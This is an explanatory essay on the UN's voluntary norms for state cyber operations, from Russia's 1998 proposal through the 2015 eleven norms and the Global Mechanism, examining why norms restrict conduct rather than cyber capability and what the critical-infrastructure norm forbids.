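# Cyber norms that restrict conduct instead of capability, and whether they suit AI

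## How the United Nations came to agree norms for cyber operations

Cyber norms are shared expectations about how states should behave when they operate in or against computer networks. Experts from 20 governments drew up the main set, a list of eleven, at the United Nations in 2015, and the General Assembly has since called on every member state to be guided by it. The list deals almost entirely with what states do, and sets no limit on the hackers, software or secret access they may have.

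Rules can restrict conduct or capability. A speed limit restricts conduct, since it binds every driver whatever the car can do. Many countries also restrict capability by capping the engine power of the motorcycles that new riders may use, and a rider can break that rule without speeding. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted conduct by forbidding the use of chemical weapons in war, but it did not restrict stockpiles, so governments went on making and storing the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added a capability limit by outlawing making and keeping them as well. A capability limit can thus be a ceiling, like the cap on engine power, or a complete ban, like the 1993 convention.

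UN documents usually say "information and communications technology", or ICT, instead of "cyber". A state's cyber capability is what it could do to computer systems, given its people, tools, access and knowledge of targets. A voluntary norm is a shared expectation of state behaviour that creates no legal obligation. Critical infrastructure means the systems that essential services depend on, such as power grids, water supply and hospitals. The UN has no common list of critical infrastructure, and states affirmed in the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) that each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical.

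### From a weapons ban to eleven norms, 1998–2015

Russia brought the subject to the United Nations in 1998, and its first text went further than anything member states have agreed since. *Letter dated 23 September 1998* (Lavrov, 1998), from Russia's ambassador to the UN, passed on a warning from the foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, that "information weapons" might have a destructive effect comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. The attached draft resolution asked governments for their views on several questions, including whether to develop legal regimes to prohibit the "development, production or use" of particularly dangerous information weapons, but it did not call for treaty negotiations. Banning use would restrict conduct, while banning development and production would restrict capability, so the proposals included a possible capability limit from the start. The draft also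 asked governments to define "information weapon", which nobody had yet done.

The weapons ban was gone from the text within about five weeks. Russia introduced its draft on 28 October in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. By then the draft mentioned only legal regimes to secure information systems and combat crime, according to a United Nations (1998) press summary. A revised draft of 2 November, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), replaced "legal regimes" with "international principles". The committee approved the resolution without a vote three days later, according to another United Nations (1998) summary.

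The Assembly has kept returning to the subject since then, and for two decades it worked mainly through Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). Each GGE is a small group of government-appointed experts that issues a report only if every member accepts it. Six GGEs worked on ICTs between 2004 and 2021. The first three had 15 members each, the fourth had 20, and the last two had 25 each.

The first group finished in 2005 without agreeing on a report. The second agreed on a modest one in 2010. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes that report's finding of a "lack of shared understanding" about norms and its advice that states keep talking. The third group went further in 2013, concluding that international law applies to states' use of ICTs. Governments have argued since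 then about how it applies.

The fourth group met in four sessions between July 2014 and June 2015. China, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel each had an expert in the group, as did Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and ten other countries. The experts agreed the eleven norms, which the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists in paragraph 13(a) to (k). The table shortens the norms and sorts them by what is expected of states.

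| Kind | Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | (c) | Not knowingly allow their territory to be a base for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs |
| Forbids | (f) | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure |
| Forbids | (k) | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use such teams for malicious activity |
| Asks for cooperation or care | (a) | Cooperate to make ICTs more stable and secure |
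| Asks for cooperation or care | (b) | Weigh all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution |
| Asks for cooperation or care | (d) | Exchange information, assist each other and prosecute terrorist and criminal use |
| Asks for cooperation or care | (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| Asks for cooperation or care | (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
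| Asks for cooperation or care | (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure comes under attack |
| Concerns tools | (i) | Keep supply chains trustworthy and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| Concerns tools | (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share remedies |

This grouping is rough, since norms (b), (e) and (g) concern a government's care in its own affairs more than its cooperation with others. But it shows that few of the eleven norms restrain a state's own operations against another state. Norms (f) and (k) do so directly, and norm (c) covers what a state lets others do from its territory. Norm (i) is the closest to a limit on capability, but states are only expected to "seek to prevent" the spread of malicious tools, and each remains free to build and keep its own.

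The experts also took note of a competing proposal from China, Russia and four Central Asian states, an international code of conduct for information security, but did not adopt it.

### From 20 states to all of them, 2015–2025

The list needed wider backing because twenty experts could not commit 193 countries. The General Assembly welcomed the report later in 2015, again without a vote, and called on all members to be guided by it. The next group of experts, the fifth, broke up in 2017 without agreeing on anything to follow it. In the 2025 United Nations report, states named the consensus reports of 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021 as the basis for their work. They named no report from the first or fifth group.

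After that failure the Assembly set up two parallel bodies, a sixth group of experts and an open-ended working group (OEWG), a negotiating body that any member state can join. Both reached consensus in 2021 and acknowledged the commitment to the 2015 norms. According to Kastelic, the working group recommended that governments survey their own efforts to carry out the norms, while the experts added an "additional layer of understanding", meaning guidance on what states are expected to do under each norm. Since then, supporters of the norms have been able to point to a text that every member state had a chance to negotiate. In the next round of talks, Cuba and Iran still complained that the 2015 process had left out too many countries.

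That next round was a second open-ended working group, which held eleven substantive sessions between 2021 and 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. By Kastelic's count, delegations spoke on norms more than 800 times. Several proposed new norms, including some on artificial intelligence, but none gained consensus, so the final report of 11 July 2025 left the number of norms at eleven. The report also took note of a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying them out. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls the agreement on a permanent UN forum a major outcome. It was probably the main one, since the previous 27 years of talks had run on a series of temporary mandates.

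### What consensus means, and what it binds

A UN body acting by consensus adopts a text without a vote when no delegation objects. This can happen quickly. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the chair asked whether the meeting wished to adopt its agenda, heard no objection and declared the matter decided. Reaching that point had taken months, because the same body had failed to agree on an agenda in March.

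Under consensus, any state can block a text, but a state can also let through one it dislikes, so agreement is weaker evidence of support than it sounds. Kastelic found no state on record as opposing the eleven norms, yet several of the governments that let them pass doubt that they are legitimate or that they work. Consensus also favours wording that each side can interpret its own way. For example, the 2025 report addresses whether to write new norms or carry out the old ones only by restating the group's mandate, which covered both.

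The norms are recommendations, as are the General Assembly resolutions that call on states to be guided by them. The 2015 experts wrote that norms do not seek to limit or prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. In 2025 states repeated this and added that norms neither replace nor alter their legal obligations, which are binding. A government that violates only a norm has therefore broken no law. If its operation also violates the UN Charter or another treaty, the legal consequences come from that treaty. The norms set a public standard and, in the words of the 2015 United Nations report, allow the international community to "assess the activities and intentions of States". A government that has accepted the standard cannot easily dismiss a complaint about its conduct as illegitimate.

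### The Global Mechanism

The permanent forum is called the Global Mechanism. Its full title is 25 words long and covers both ICT developments and responsible state behaviour. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, a perspective from the European think tank interface, describes the length as a sign of the compromises behind it. All 193 member states belong to the forum. The General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16, and Egriselda López of El Salvador chairs it for the first two years.

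The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes a plenary and a round of thematic meetings in each of the first four years, then a review conference in the fifth. The conference can change how the forum works but does not decide whether it continues. The Mechanism's agenda follows the five subjects that the working groups handled, namely threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with weaker defences. On norms, the mandate covers the existing eleven, ways to carry them out and possible additions. Every decision needs consensus in the plenary.

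The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security held an organisational session on 30–31 March 2026 and its first substantive session on 20–24 July. The July session agreed a two-year agenda, which was progress after the disputes in March. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia disputed how the chair had been nominated. Russia and Iran also wanted one agenda item to follow a particular paragraph of the founding documents more closely, while the European Union and Canada replied that singling it out would reopen the agreement. The dispute matters because Kastelic cites this same paragraph as the source of the forum's authority to discuss additional norms.

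Two thematic groups are to do the detailed work, and they first meet in New York on 7–11 December 2026. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, one group addresses specific challenges in ICT security and the other is to speed up capacity-building, which means training and equipping states that lack expertise. According to UNIDIR's summary of the July session, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, Australia and Egypt lead the first group, which focuses on emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the second, which focuses on the basic capacities a state needs to protect such infrastructure and put the agreed framework into practice. López arranged a pool of experts for the meetings and circulated guiding questions in November.

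The thematic groups can only make recommendations. In March Brazil warned that they would become talking shops unless states agreed how their recommendations would reach the plenary. States also disagree about how much outside advice the groups should hear. In the first accreditation round for companies, universities and campaign groups, states blocked 50 of 92 applicants from the plenary. Any state could block an applicant without giving a reason. López consulted the eight governments that had objected, but none changed its position. Canada and its allies say outside experts may still take part throughout the thematic groups. Iran argues that the plenary's rules apply there too, and Russia wants member states to approve each outside speaker.

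### The dispute over binding rules

These procedural fights reflect a disagreement about whether voluntary norms are enough. Russia says they are not, and has proposed the outline of a UN convention on international information security. Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsored the latest version, and Iran and Pakistan have also spoken for a binding instrument. According to Kastelic, supporters argue that a voluntary rule cannot keep the peace, that technology has moved on since 2015, and that the lack of obligation benefits only states with more developed ICT capabilities. The last argument has some force, because a state with many options gives up the most when rules become compulsory. But it is awkward for Russia to make, because Russia is among the better-equipped states.

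Canada, Estonia, Germany, Poland and the United States have answered that the real problem is that states do not comply with what they have already accepted, and that governments should put the existing norms into practice before negotiating anything new. Most of the states that spoke on norms in 2023 took a similar view, as did a broad majority in March 2026. Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and South Africa have argued that states can do both at once. China has said the same, and at the March session it was the only delegation to stress that developing the framework matters as much as implementing it.

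Both camps agree that states break the norms, but they disagree over whether a legal duty would change that. Under a treaty, the victim of a violation would have a legal claim instead of only a political complaint. It would still have to show who was responsible, though, and a treaty does not make that easier. There is little evidence that either a convention or another decade of voluntary implementation would improve states' behaviour.

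A rule can restrict conduct or capability whether or not it is binding. The Geneva Protocol, for example, was binding law but restricted only use. A cyber convention could make the existing norms binding without limiting any state's arsenal, or it could revive the ban on development and production that Russia suggested in September 1998.

Russia pressed for legally binding agreements again in July 2026, and its delegation gave them particular emphasis, according to NAIIS, a Russian information security association that takes part in the talks. NAIIS also wants the Mechanism to move towards such agreements. Because the Mechanism works by consensus, states that oppose a convention can block it, but they cannot make the Mechanism drop the question without Russia's agreement.

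## The argument from the missing measure

The eleven norms restrict what states do, and a common defence of that choice starts from the fact that nobody has found a good way to measure what a state could do to computer systems. Pleil (2024), a researcher at the Berlin business school ESMT, made the case to a general audience in *Don’t sanction cyberweapons — sanction how they’re used*. She wrote that governments cannot count cyberweapons as they count conventional ones, that few states would accept the inspections a treaty would need, and that governments should therefore agree to ban certain malicious actions.

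1. A ceiling on a capability needs a unit, and the unit has to track military effect.
2. Cyber capability has no such unit.
3. Inspection would expose cyber capabilities, and exposure would destroy their value.
4. Conduct, unlike capability, shows in its effects.
5. Agreements should therefore restrict conduct.

This argument could be used to justify agreements that restrict conduct instead of capability, or to explain why states chose that approach in 2015. The two claims need different evidence, because a government can have a good reason for a policy but adopt it for other reasons.

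### Four obstacles to a cyber arms treaty

Most of the argument's premises come from *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018) by Borghard and Lonergan, then research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. They attributed the absence of treaties to four obstacles. First, states cannot easily measure each other's relative strength in cyberspace. Second, states cannot predict the military effects of new techniques, because these can appear with almost no warning, whereas new nuclear weapons took years to develop and rivals could often observe their progress. Third, governments could not detect cheating without deep access to each other's networks. Fourth, a government that did detect cheating would have trouble proving who was responsible and choosing a proportionate punishment, especially if the violation was discovered long afterwards or did only virtual damage.

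The difficulty of proving and punishing violations counts against rules of conduct as much as against limits on weapons, since both require someone to identify the violator and respond. Borghard and Lonergan do not go as far as the argument's conclusion. They recommend confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and exchanges of information, which make a state's intentions easier to understand without limiting its forces.

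Later that year, Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*, gave another reason to doubt limits on the quantity or quality of cyber arms. They saw the main danger in operations that exploit economies and critical infrastructure or undermine public trust in essential systems. A state could carry out such operations while staying within almost any such limit. This is a stronger reason for restricting conduct than the difficulty of counting, because it would hold even if cyber arms could be measured perfectly.

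### What a ceiling has to count

A ceiling on weapons reassures a state only if a rival that stays under it can't gain a decisive advantage. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the number of heavy weapons its parties could deploy on the continent. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, credit the treaty with drastic reductions in offensive weapons. Counting tanks worked because an army with twice as many could usually do more damage, and tanks are hard to hide.

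Arms control has often managed with poor units of measurement, though. Treaties have counted an old tank the same as a new one. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Negotiators accepted these distortions because both sides knew about them and could allow for them. A unit therefore only has to track military effect well enough that the error cannot hide a decisive advantage.

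That weaker requirement allows proxies. Lewis (2026), in RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary for a British defence think tank, suggests that governments exchange figures on the size of their cyber forces and, in general terms, their cyber budgets. He proposes this to build confidence, but a treaty could in principle cap the same figures. The cap would probably provide little reassurance, because fifty excellent operators may achieve more than a thousand mediocre ones, and a government could move work to contractors or friendly criminals who appear in no official headcount. Borghard and Lonergan think that skill may be easier to assess than an arsenal, but they doubt that states could write or enforce an agreement limiting it, particularly when private companies employ so many of the people who have it.

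### The same ceiling for warheads and exploits

The most obvious thing to count is the exploit, code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Suppose that two states, A and B, adopt the same limit for exploits, and that A holds exactly 1,550.

Forty of A's exploits depend on one flaw in a popular email server. The manufacturer discovers the flaw and issues an update, or patch, that removes it. A's forty files have not changed, but they now work only against servers without the patch. If the treaty counts files, A remains at its ceiling with forty weapons of uncertain value. If the treaty counts working exploits, and an exploit stops counting once most targets have the patch, A's total will drop to 1,510 on a date that depends on how quickly server owners around the world install it. A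 may then build forty replacements, if somebody can establish that the date has passed. By contrast, dismantling one warhead leaves 1,549, and a rival cannot cancel forty warheads by repairing something at home. Missile defences might stop some in flight, but they would not change the count.

Suppose that B holds one exploit, for a flaw present on a million machines, while each of A's 1,550 works on only one. B can reach about 645 times as many machines as A, and under the treaty it may still acquire 1,549 more exploits. Counting machines instead does not help much, because A's 1,550 might control power stations while B's million are home routers. To weight each machine by its importance, inspectors would have to know what it does and what depends on it, which often even its owner does not know.

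Copying adds a difficulty that nuclear weapons don't pose. Code costs nothing to duplicate, as Pleil points out, and deleting it from one device proves little because a copy may survive on a backup. If every copy counts, A breaks the treaty by backing up its files. Otherwise, the parties need a rule for when an altered version becomes a new exploit, because attackers routinely alter their code for each target.

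Even a correct total would leave out much of what makes a state dangerous. Borghard and Lonergan observe that an attack often needs tools and access specific to its target. An exploit for a water plant's controllers may be useless to a state that cannot get into the plant's network. The total is also unstable. Some of the most valuable exploits are zero-days, which rely on flaws not yet publicly known. Reinhold and Reuter call the zero-day a "one-shot weapon", because its use reveals the flaw. A state's arsenal can therefore shrink when the state attacks someone or when another state uses the same flaw first.

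The argument that exploits have no unit of measure is strong, but it does not rule out measuring some parts of cyber capability. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, Reinhold (2023) proposes classifying cyberweapons by technical features that an examiner can measure. This could help experts agree on what a piece of software is for, but they would need the software in hand, and the classifications would not add up to a total that two governments could compare. Testers can also run an AI system that does an attacker's work against a simulated network and score the result, an option that negotiators did not have in 2015.

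### What an inspector would learn

Inspectors can count warheads without making them less dangerous, but an owner who shows inspectors an exploit to prove it exists can lose it as a weapon. The exploit depends on the defender not knowing about the flaw, and anyone who has seen the code can warn the manufacturer and have the flaw patched.

Inspection would also expose the inspected state's defences. Programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere, so Borghard and Lonergan reason that a government would have to open all its networks to inspectors. The inspectors would then learn where those networks are weak and could use that knowledge to break into them. States might instead try to check on each other remotely, as they did with spy satellites during the Cold War, but unlike satellite surveillance, this would require breaking into the other state's networks. A government that found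 the intruder might be unable to tell whether the purpose was to check compliance, steal secrets or prepare an attack, and it might assume the worst and retaliate.

Chemical weapons once posed a similar problem, since factories that make pesticides or plastics also have secrets to protect. Negotiators solved it well enough to give the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspectorate. Part of the solution was "managed access", under which the host may shield sensitive items from view while still letting inspectors resolve the concern that prompted the inspection. An expert interviewed for *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) recalled that negotiators developed the principle specifically to make inspections of suspect sites possible. On this view, states can negotiate how intrusive inspections are, though they have hardly begun to do so for cyber weapons.

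Cryptography may offer a counterpart to managed access. Reinhold and colleagues designed ExTRUST, a scheme for reducing stockpiles of exploits without revealing their contents. One version uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result from data that each keeps secret. Two states could discover that they hold the same flaw and agree to have it repaired, without showing each other the rest of their collections. This is an ingenious answer to the claim that exploits cannot be compared without destroying their value. But Reinhold and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and it could not reveal a flaw that a state chose not to enter.

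The chemical comparison is weakest for hidden stocks. Another of the experts pointed out that a military chemical programme needs large facilities and produces hundreds or thousands of tons of material, which gives inspectors a lot to look for, while a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop". States could probably design inspections that protected their secrets, but it is much harder to see how those inspections would find something as small as a laptop.

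### What shows when a state acts

A rule of conduct avoids much of this, at least when the forbidden conduct does damage. If the power fails or a hospital loses its records, the victim notices without inspecting anyone's arsenal. Advocates of an international cyberwar convention add that states limited the possession of nuclear weapons partly because a response to their use might come too late to matter. Few cyber attacks could do such sweeping and permanent harm, so the advocates argue that governments can wait for an attack and judge it afterwards.

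The premise is weaker for conduct that disrupts nothing. A state may enter another's power grid and stay there for years without interrupting the supply. Lewis describes violations of sovereignty in cyberspace as "routine and not immediately detectable". Even when damage is visible, it may not be clear who caused it, which is a separate problem of evidence. The argument therefore supports a rule against causing damage better than a rule against breaking in.

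### Counting, defining and inspecting

Writers on cyber arms control often treat counting weapons, banning a category of weapons, and verification (checking that parties keep an agreement) as a single problem. ESMT Berlin's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024), a press release on research by Pleil and her colleagues, describes it as impossible to "count weapons or ban an entire category" and treats both as verification problems. The three are different problems, because a treaty can ban a whole category without counting anything, and states can agree to a treaty that nobody can verify.

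| What is missing | Ceiling on cyberweapons | Ban on possessing them | Rule of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of capability | States cannot set a meaningful number | No effect, because zero needs no unit | No effect |
| A definition that separates weapons from ordinary software | Nobody knows what to count | Nobody knows what to give up | Little effect if the rule names a harm or a target |
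| Inspection that states would tolerate | Nobody can check the total | Nobody can check for hidden stocks | Others have to detect breaches from outside |

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the clearest example of a ban with neither a unit of measurement nor inspections. It forbids developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons in any quantity. An attempt to add a verification system failed in 2001, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 position paper, describes a formal regime as still politically out of reach after decades of negotiation. States were able to agree on the ban without inspections, but the lack of them let the Soviet Union, a founding party, violate it for years with a large secret weapons programme.

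The missing metric alone therefore cannot rule out a ban on cyberweapons. The lack of a definition is more serious. Defenders test their own networks with the tools that attackers use, and many of the items involved are ordinary. As Pleil puts it, states can ban landmines or nuclear weapons but cannot ban USB sticks or computers. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) found many such ambiguities in an attempt to add "intrusion software" to an international export control list. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, which reviews the arguments on both sides, treats definition and verification as separate challenges and notes that no proposed definition of a cyberweapon has won universal acceptance.

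The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a way round even this. Because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, its general-purpose criterion treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. A cyber treaty could likewise forbid exploits held for sabotage and permit those held for research and defence. The obstacle would probably be espionage, because governments would insist on listing it as a permitted purpose, and an exploit that lets a spy into a power company would often let a saboteur in too. Defining weapons by purpose worked for chemicals because the parties could agree on which purposes to allow, and because the quantities a state held gave some clue to its intentions.

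### What the interviewed experts thought

Pleil's article is based on an interview study she published with Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter of the Technical University of Darmstadt. They asked experts about the main challenges for a cyber arms control agreement. They then described how the Chemical Weapons Convention works, with its lists of chemicals, independent inspections and general-purpose criterion, and asked whether any of it would transfer. After the interviews, they sorted passages by theme. The challenges listed in the abstract include dual use, the spread of weapons, constant technical change, the importance of the private sector, and difficulties in defining weapons, verifying them and attributing attacks.

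Several of the published remarks fit the argument. On verification, one expert said that cyberweapons are "not tangible, physical, material systems that can be counted or weighed". Another said there was no clear definition of a cyber arm. A third wanted "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation", and cited chemical weapons as a precedent. A fourth thought that in a realistic agreement, the states with such capabilities would settle which targets are acceptable. According to ESMT Berlin, Pleil concluded from the research that neither controlling cyberweapons nor any other technological regulation of cyberspace would work, and said that experts saw no chance of verification.

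Some of the experts did not treat verification as an insoluble problem. One said that whether to create a body to verify an agreement was now "more a question of political will", and another that verification would require a globally recognised way of attributing attacks. The published remarks illustrate the themes, so they show that at least one expert held each view, but not how many others did. The interviewers' questions may also have shaped the answers. They asked about "unsolvable problems" and mentioned the difficulty of defining a cyberweapon when asking about the general-purpose criterion. The study is useful evidence of what specialists see as obstacles, but weaker evidence that those obstacles are insurmountable, and it does not test which of them influenced governments.

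An expert quoted in it gave a reason unrelated to measurement, saying that governments "are not going to give up the advantage" because cyberweapons have many military, intelligence and commercial uses.

### Why the argument does not favour voluntary norms

If capability ceilings fail, one advantage of a rule of conduct is that it can outlast the technology of its day. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 prohibited poison in war, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect civilians and the wounded. Both remain in force although weapons have changed greatly since. A list of forbidden software might be obsolete within months, while a rule against cutting off a city's water would still make sense. The Stimson Center favours regulating behaviour and outcomes partly for this reason.

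But the premises show only that one alternative to rules of conduct is bad, not that such rules work. A reader who accepts them all could still prefer confidence-building measures, as Borghard and Lonergan do, or conclude that no agreement is worth having. The premises also give no reason to keep the rules voluntary, since a binding ban on attacking hospitals doesn't need a unit of measurement any more than a voluntary one does. Pleil herself complains that states often violate the existing norms, and she wants to make them more binding and hold violators to account.

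Academic advocates of an international cyberwar convention concede that limits on developing or possessing cyberweapons would be impractical, mainly because so much of the technology has civilian uses. They would instead forbid states to use cyberweapons first, or to use them against certain targets. To verify compliance, states would have to establish who carried out an attack after it happened, but would not need to know what weapons their rivals hold.

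The convention would create a joint body to investigate attacks, modelled on the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. That network was designed to have 337 facilities that detect nuclear explosions and to share the results with every member, including those that cannot collect the data. The treaty is still not in force, but the same principle applies to cyberattacks. A shared investigator would help countries that lack forensic skills, and its findings would be more credible than one government's accusation against its rival. The convention would also specify what counts as an act of war in cyberspace and authorise responses collectively, to discourage victims from hitting back too hard or at the wrong target.

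Advocates also argue that states most need precise obligations, with penalties attached, when they cannot see what others are doing, because vague promises make bad faith hard to recognise. Sceptics think states should avoid binding rules in those conditions. Research on international institutions gives the advocates some support, since informal arrangements tend to work best in small groups with similar interests, and the cyber problem involves nearly every country. A Wilson Center paper on a possible cyber treaty with Russia adds that earlier arms treaties provided forums for resolving problems. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for instance, had a standing consultative group with experts from its 22 signatories.

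The proposal's main weakness is participation. If the strongest states refuse to join, the convention would mainly bind the states least able to break it. Advocates suggest encouraging states to join with technical help, shared intelligence and aid after attacks, which might attract poorer countries. The United States, China and Russia need such help much less, and their absence would matter most. Advocates suspect that the main barrier may be the reluctance of powerful states, mostly Western ones, to give up an advantage.

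Powerful governments have sometimes been willing to discuss restrictions on conduct, and even to treat them as arms control. The Wilson Center's *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* reported that the United States and China held talks during the Obama administration on banning peacetime attacks on each other's critical infrastructure. It described the agreement they sought as the first on cyber arms control.

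### Whether the missing measure explains what states did

If states at the United Nations had chosen norms over capability limits because cyber weapons have no unit of measure, the record should show some sign of it. A state might have proposed a ceiling and failed because nobody could agree how to count, or an official text might have cited the difficulty as a reason for choosing norms. The 2015 experts instead defended norms as a standard for judging states, which is useful whether or not anyone can count arsenals. The capability limit that Russia suggested in 1998 was a ban, which could have failed for lack of a definition but didn't require a unit.

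The best evidence for the measurement explanation is a remark by Lewis about confidence-building measures. The expert groups of 2010 and 2013 took their ideas for such measures from Cold War agreements in Europe, which relied on thresholds, ceilings and advance notice of military activity. Lewis writes that these elements are absent from the 2025 working group's report because it is hard to see how they would apply to something intangible. This credibly explains why the UN texts contain no numbers, but not why states made their rules of conduct voluntary or why those rules do not cover some of the conduct that matters most.

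Lewis's own explanation is mainly political. He argues that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations. UN negotiators routinely leave out espionage and have discussed offensive operations only in general terms. Russia and China objected to direct references to the laws of armed conflict, arguing that these would legitimise war in cyberspace. According to Lewis, some Western governments did not mind the resulting impasse because it left them free to act within the limits of existing law. This explanation fits the record better than the missing metric does, because a government that wanted to keep its options open would resist both ceilings and clear, binding rules on conduct, while difficulty with counting would explain only the resistance to ceilings.

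Distrust of Russia also played a part. Lewis believes that Moscow proposed a binding agreement to hold back the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind. Washington and its allies have been suspicious of the idea ever since, and they also fear that Russia would use an agreement to restrict speech. This distrust helps explain why a treaty has made so little progress, but it explains less about why Russia dropped the weapons ban from its 1998 draft, and it doesn't explain why other governments have not proposed their own treaty.

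Lewis attaches most importance to the absence of an existential threat. The United States and the Soviet Union began their long series of arms negotiations after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought them close to nuclear war. No cyber attack has frightened governments to the same degree. This is a persuasive explanation for the lack of urgency, but states have restricted weapons that threatened nobody's existence. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans the use, manufacture and transfer of weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, though the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. The strongest military powers may join a ban only when they are afraid, even if other states will agree to one without that fear.

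Nuclear and conventional arms treaties had good units of measurement and well-tested inspection methods, which helped states write the agreements but could not keep them in place once political relations had broken down. The United States and Russia both left their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and withdrew from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, although warheads and tanks had not become harder to count.

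The measurement and political explanations partly overlap. Governments hide their exploits because secrecy preserves their value, and the secrecy makes comparison harder. A government that wants to keep its offensive options also has good reason to emphasize how hard they are to count, so official complaints about measurement are poor evidence of motive. A reliable measure would let states write a ceiling that they cannot write today, but all of Lewis's objections would still stand, and the governments with the most to limit would probably still refuse to sign.

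## What the critical infrastructure norm forbids

Norm 13(f) of the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) asks states not to carry out or knowingly support ICT activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its ability to serve the public. The norm covers only activity that breaches the state's obligations under international law.

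The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), from the sixth such group, includes five paragraphs of guidance on this norm. Each phrase in the norm sets a condition, so an operation can do serious harm and still fall outside it.

### What the phrases cover

A state can break the norm through its own soldiers, spies and officials, or by knowingly supporting someone else's operation. Weaver (2020), Australia's member of the group that wrote the 2021 commentary, explains in *Submission of Australia’s independent expert* that the reference to support stops states from evading the norm by using proxies. Because the support must be given "knowingly", a government doesn't break the norm if it helps without realising it, for example when a state-owned company rents servers to a customer who turns out to work for a foreign hacking unit. It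 is less clear whether a government breaks the norm by merely tolerating hackers on its territory, because it knows about their activity but may give them no help.

Norm (f) covers only ICT activity. It does not apply to a missile that destroys a power station or a ship that cuts a submarine cable with its anchor. Tonga, which depends on such cables, told the July 2026 session of the Global Mechanism that existing norms squarely address their sabotage, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Norm (f) addresses it only if the saboteur works through a computer system.

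Damage is the more serious of the two results the norm describes. The experts did not define it, but it plainly includes physically destroying a generator, and probably includes wiping a hospital's computers so that staff have to rebuild them. "Otherwise impairs" sets a lower threshold. For example, an attacker who floods a bank's website with traffic breaks nothing, but customers cannot reach their accounts.

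The sentence doesn't make clear whether impairment must also be intentional. "Intentionally" comes directly before "damages", and the 2021 commentary repeats the phrasing without clarifying it. It makes more sense to apply the word to both damage and impairment. Otherwise, a state would violate the norm by accidentally slowing down a power station but not by accidentally destroying one.

The closing words, "to provide services to the public", seem to qualify only impairment, not damage. Suppose a state disrupts the computers of a shipyard that builds warships. The victim may regard its defence industry as critical, as the United States does, but the disruption interrupts no public service. If the state instead wrecks the shipyard's machinery, the norm might still apply, because damage to critical infrastructure appears to be enough. The commentary gives some support to a narrower reading,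 since it justifies the norm by the risk of harm to the population.

The norm does not specify whose infrastructure it protects. Lawfare's *Secretary Of State John Kerry On "An Open and Secure Internet"* quotes an American version from May 2015 that referred to "another country's critical infrastructure". The agreed text does not include that phrase, so it might technically cover a government that cut off its own citizens' telephone network. In practice, governments invoke the norm against attacks from abroad, and the commentary's practical advice concerns infrastructure in another state.

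### Each state decides what is critical

The 2021 commentary gives only examples of critical infrastructure, including health care, energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications, elections and the technical systems that keep the internet running across borders. The experts added that states could still designate other sectors and that omitting a sector did not condone attacks on it. Weaver had told the group that some governments were reluctant to emphasise particular sectors because attackers might take a sector's omission as permission to attack it.

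This freedom suits countries with unusual needs. Vanuatu told the July session that its early warning and emergency broadcast systems keep natural hazards from becoming humanitarian catastrophes, and it asked other states to affirm that the norms protect such systems. A single global list might easily have left them out.

The drawback is that the victim sets the scope of a rule meant to restrain the attacker, and it could designate almost everything. The US list of 16 sectors, drawn up in 2013, includes commercial facilities, which is broad enough to include film studios. In 2014 North Korea attacked Sony Pictures and made thousands of computers inoperable, according to *Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter* (2016), given to a House committee by the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues. Under the US list, that attack might count as damage to critical infrastructure, although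 few people would consider a film studio as critical as a water plant. As the category widens, an accusation under norm (f) becomes a weaker indication of how serious an attack was.

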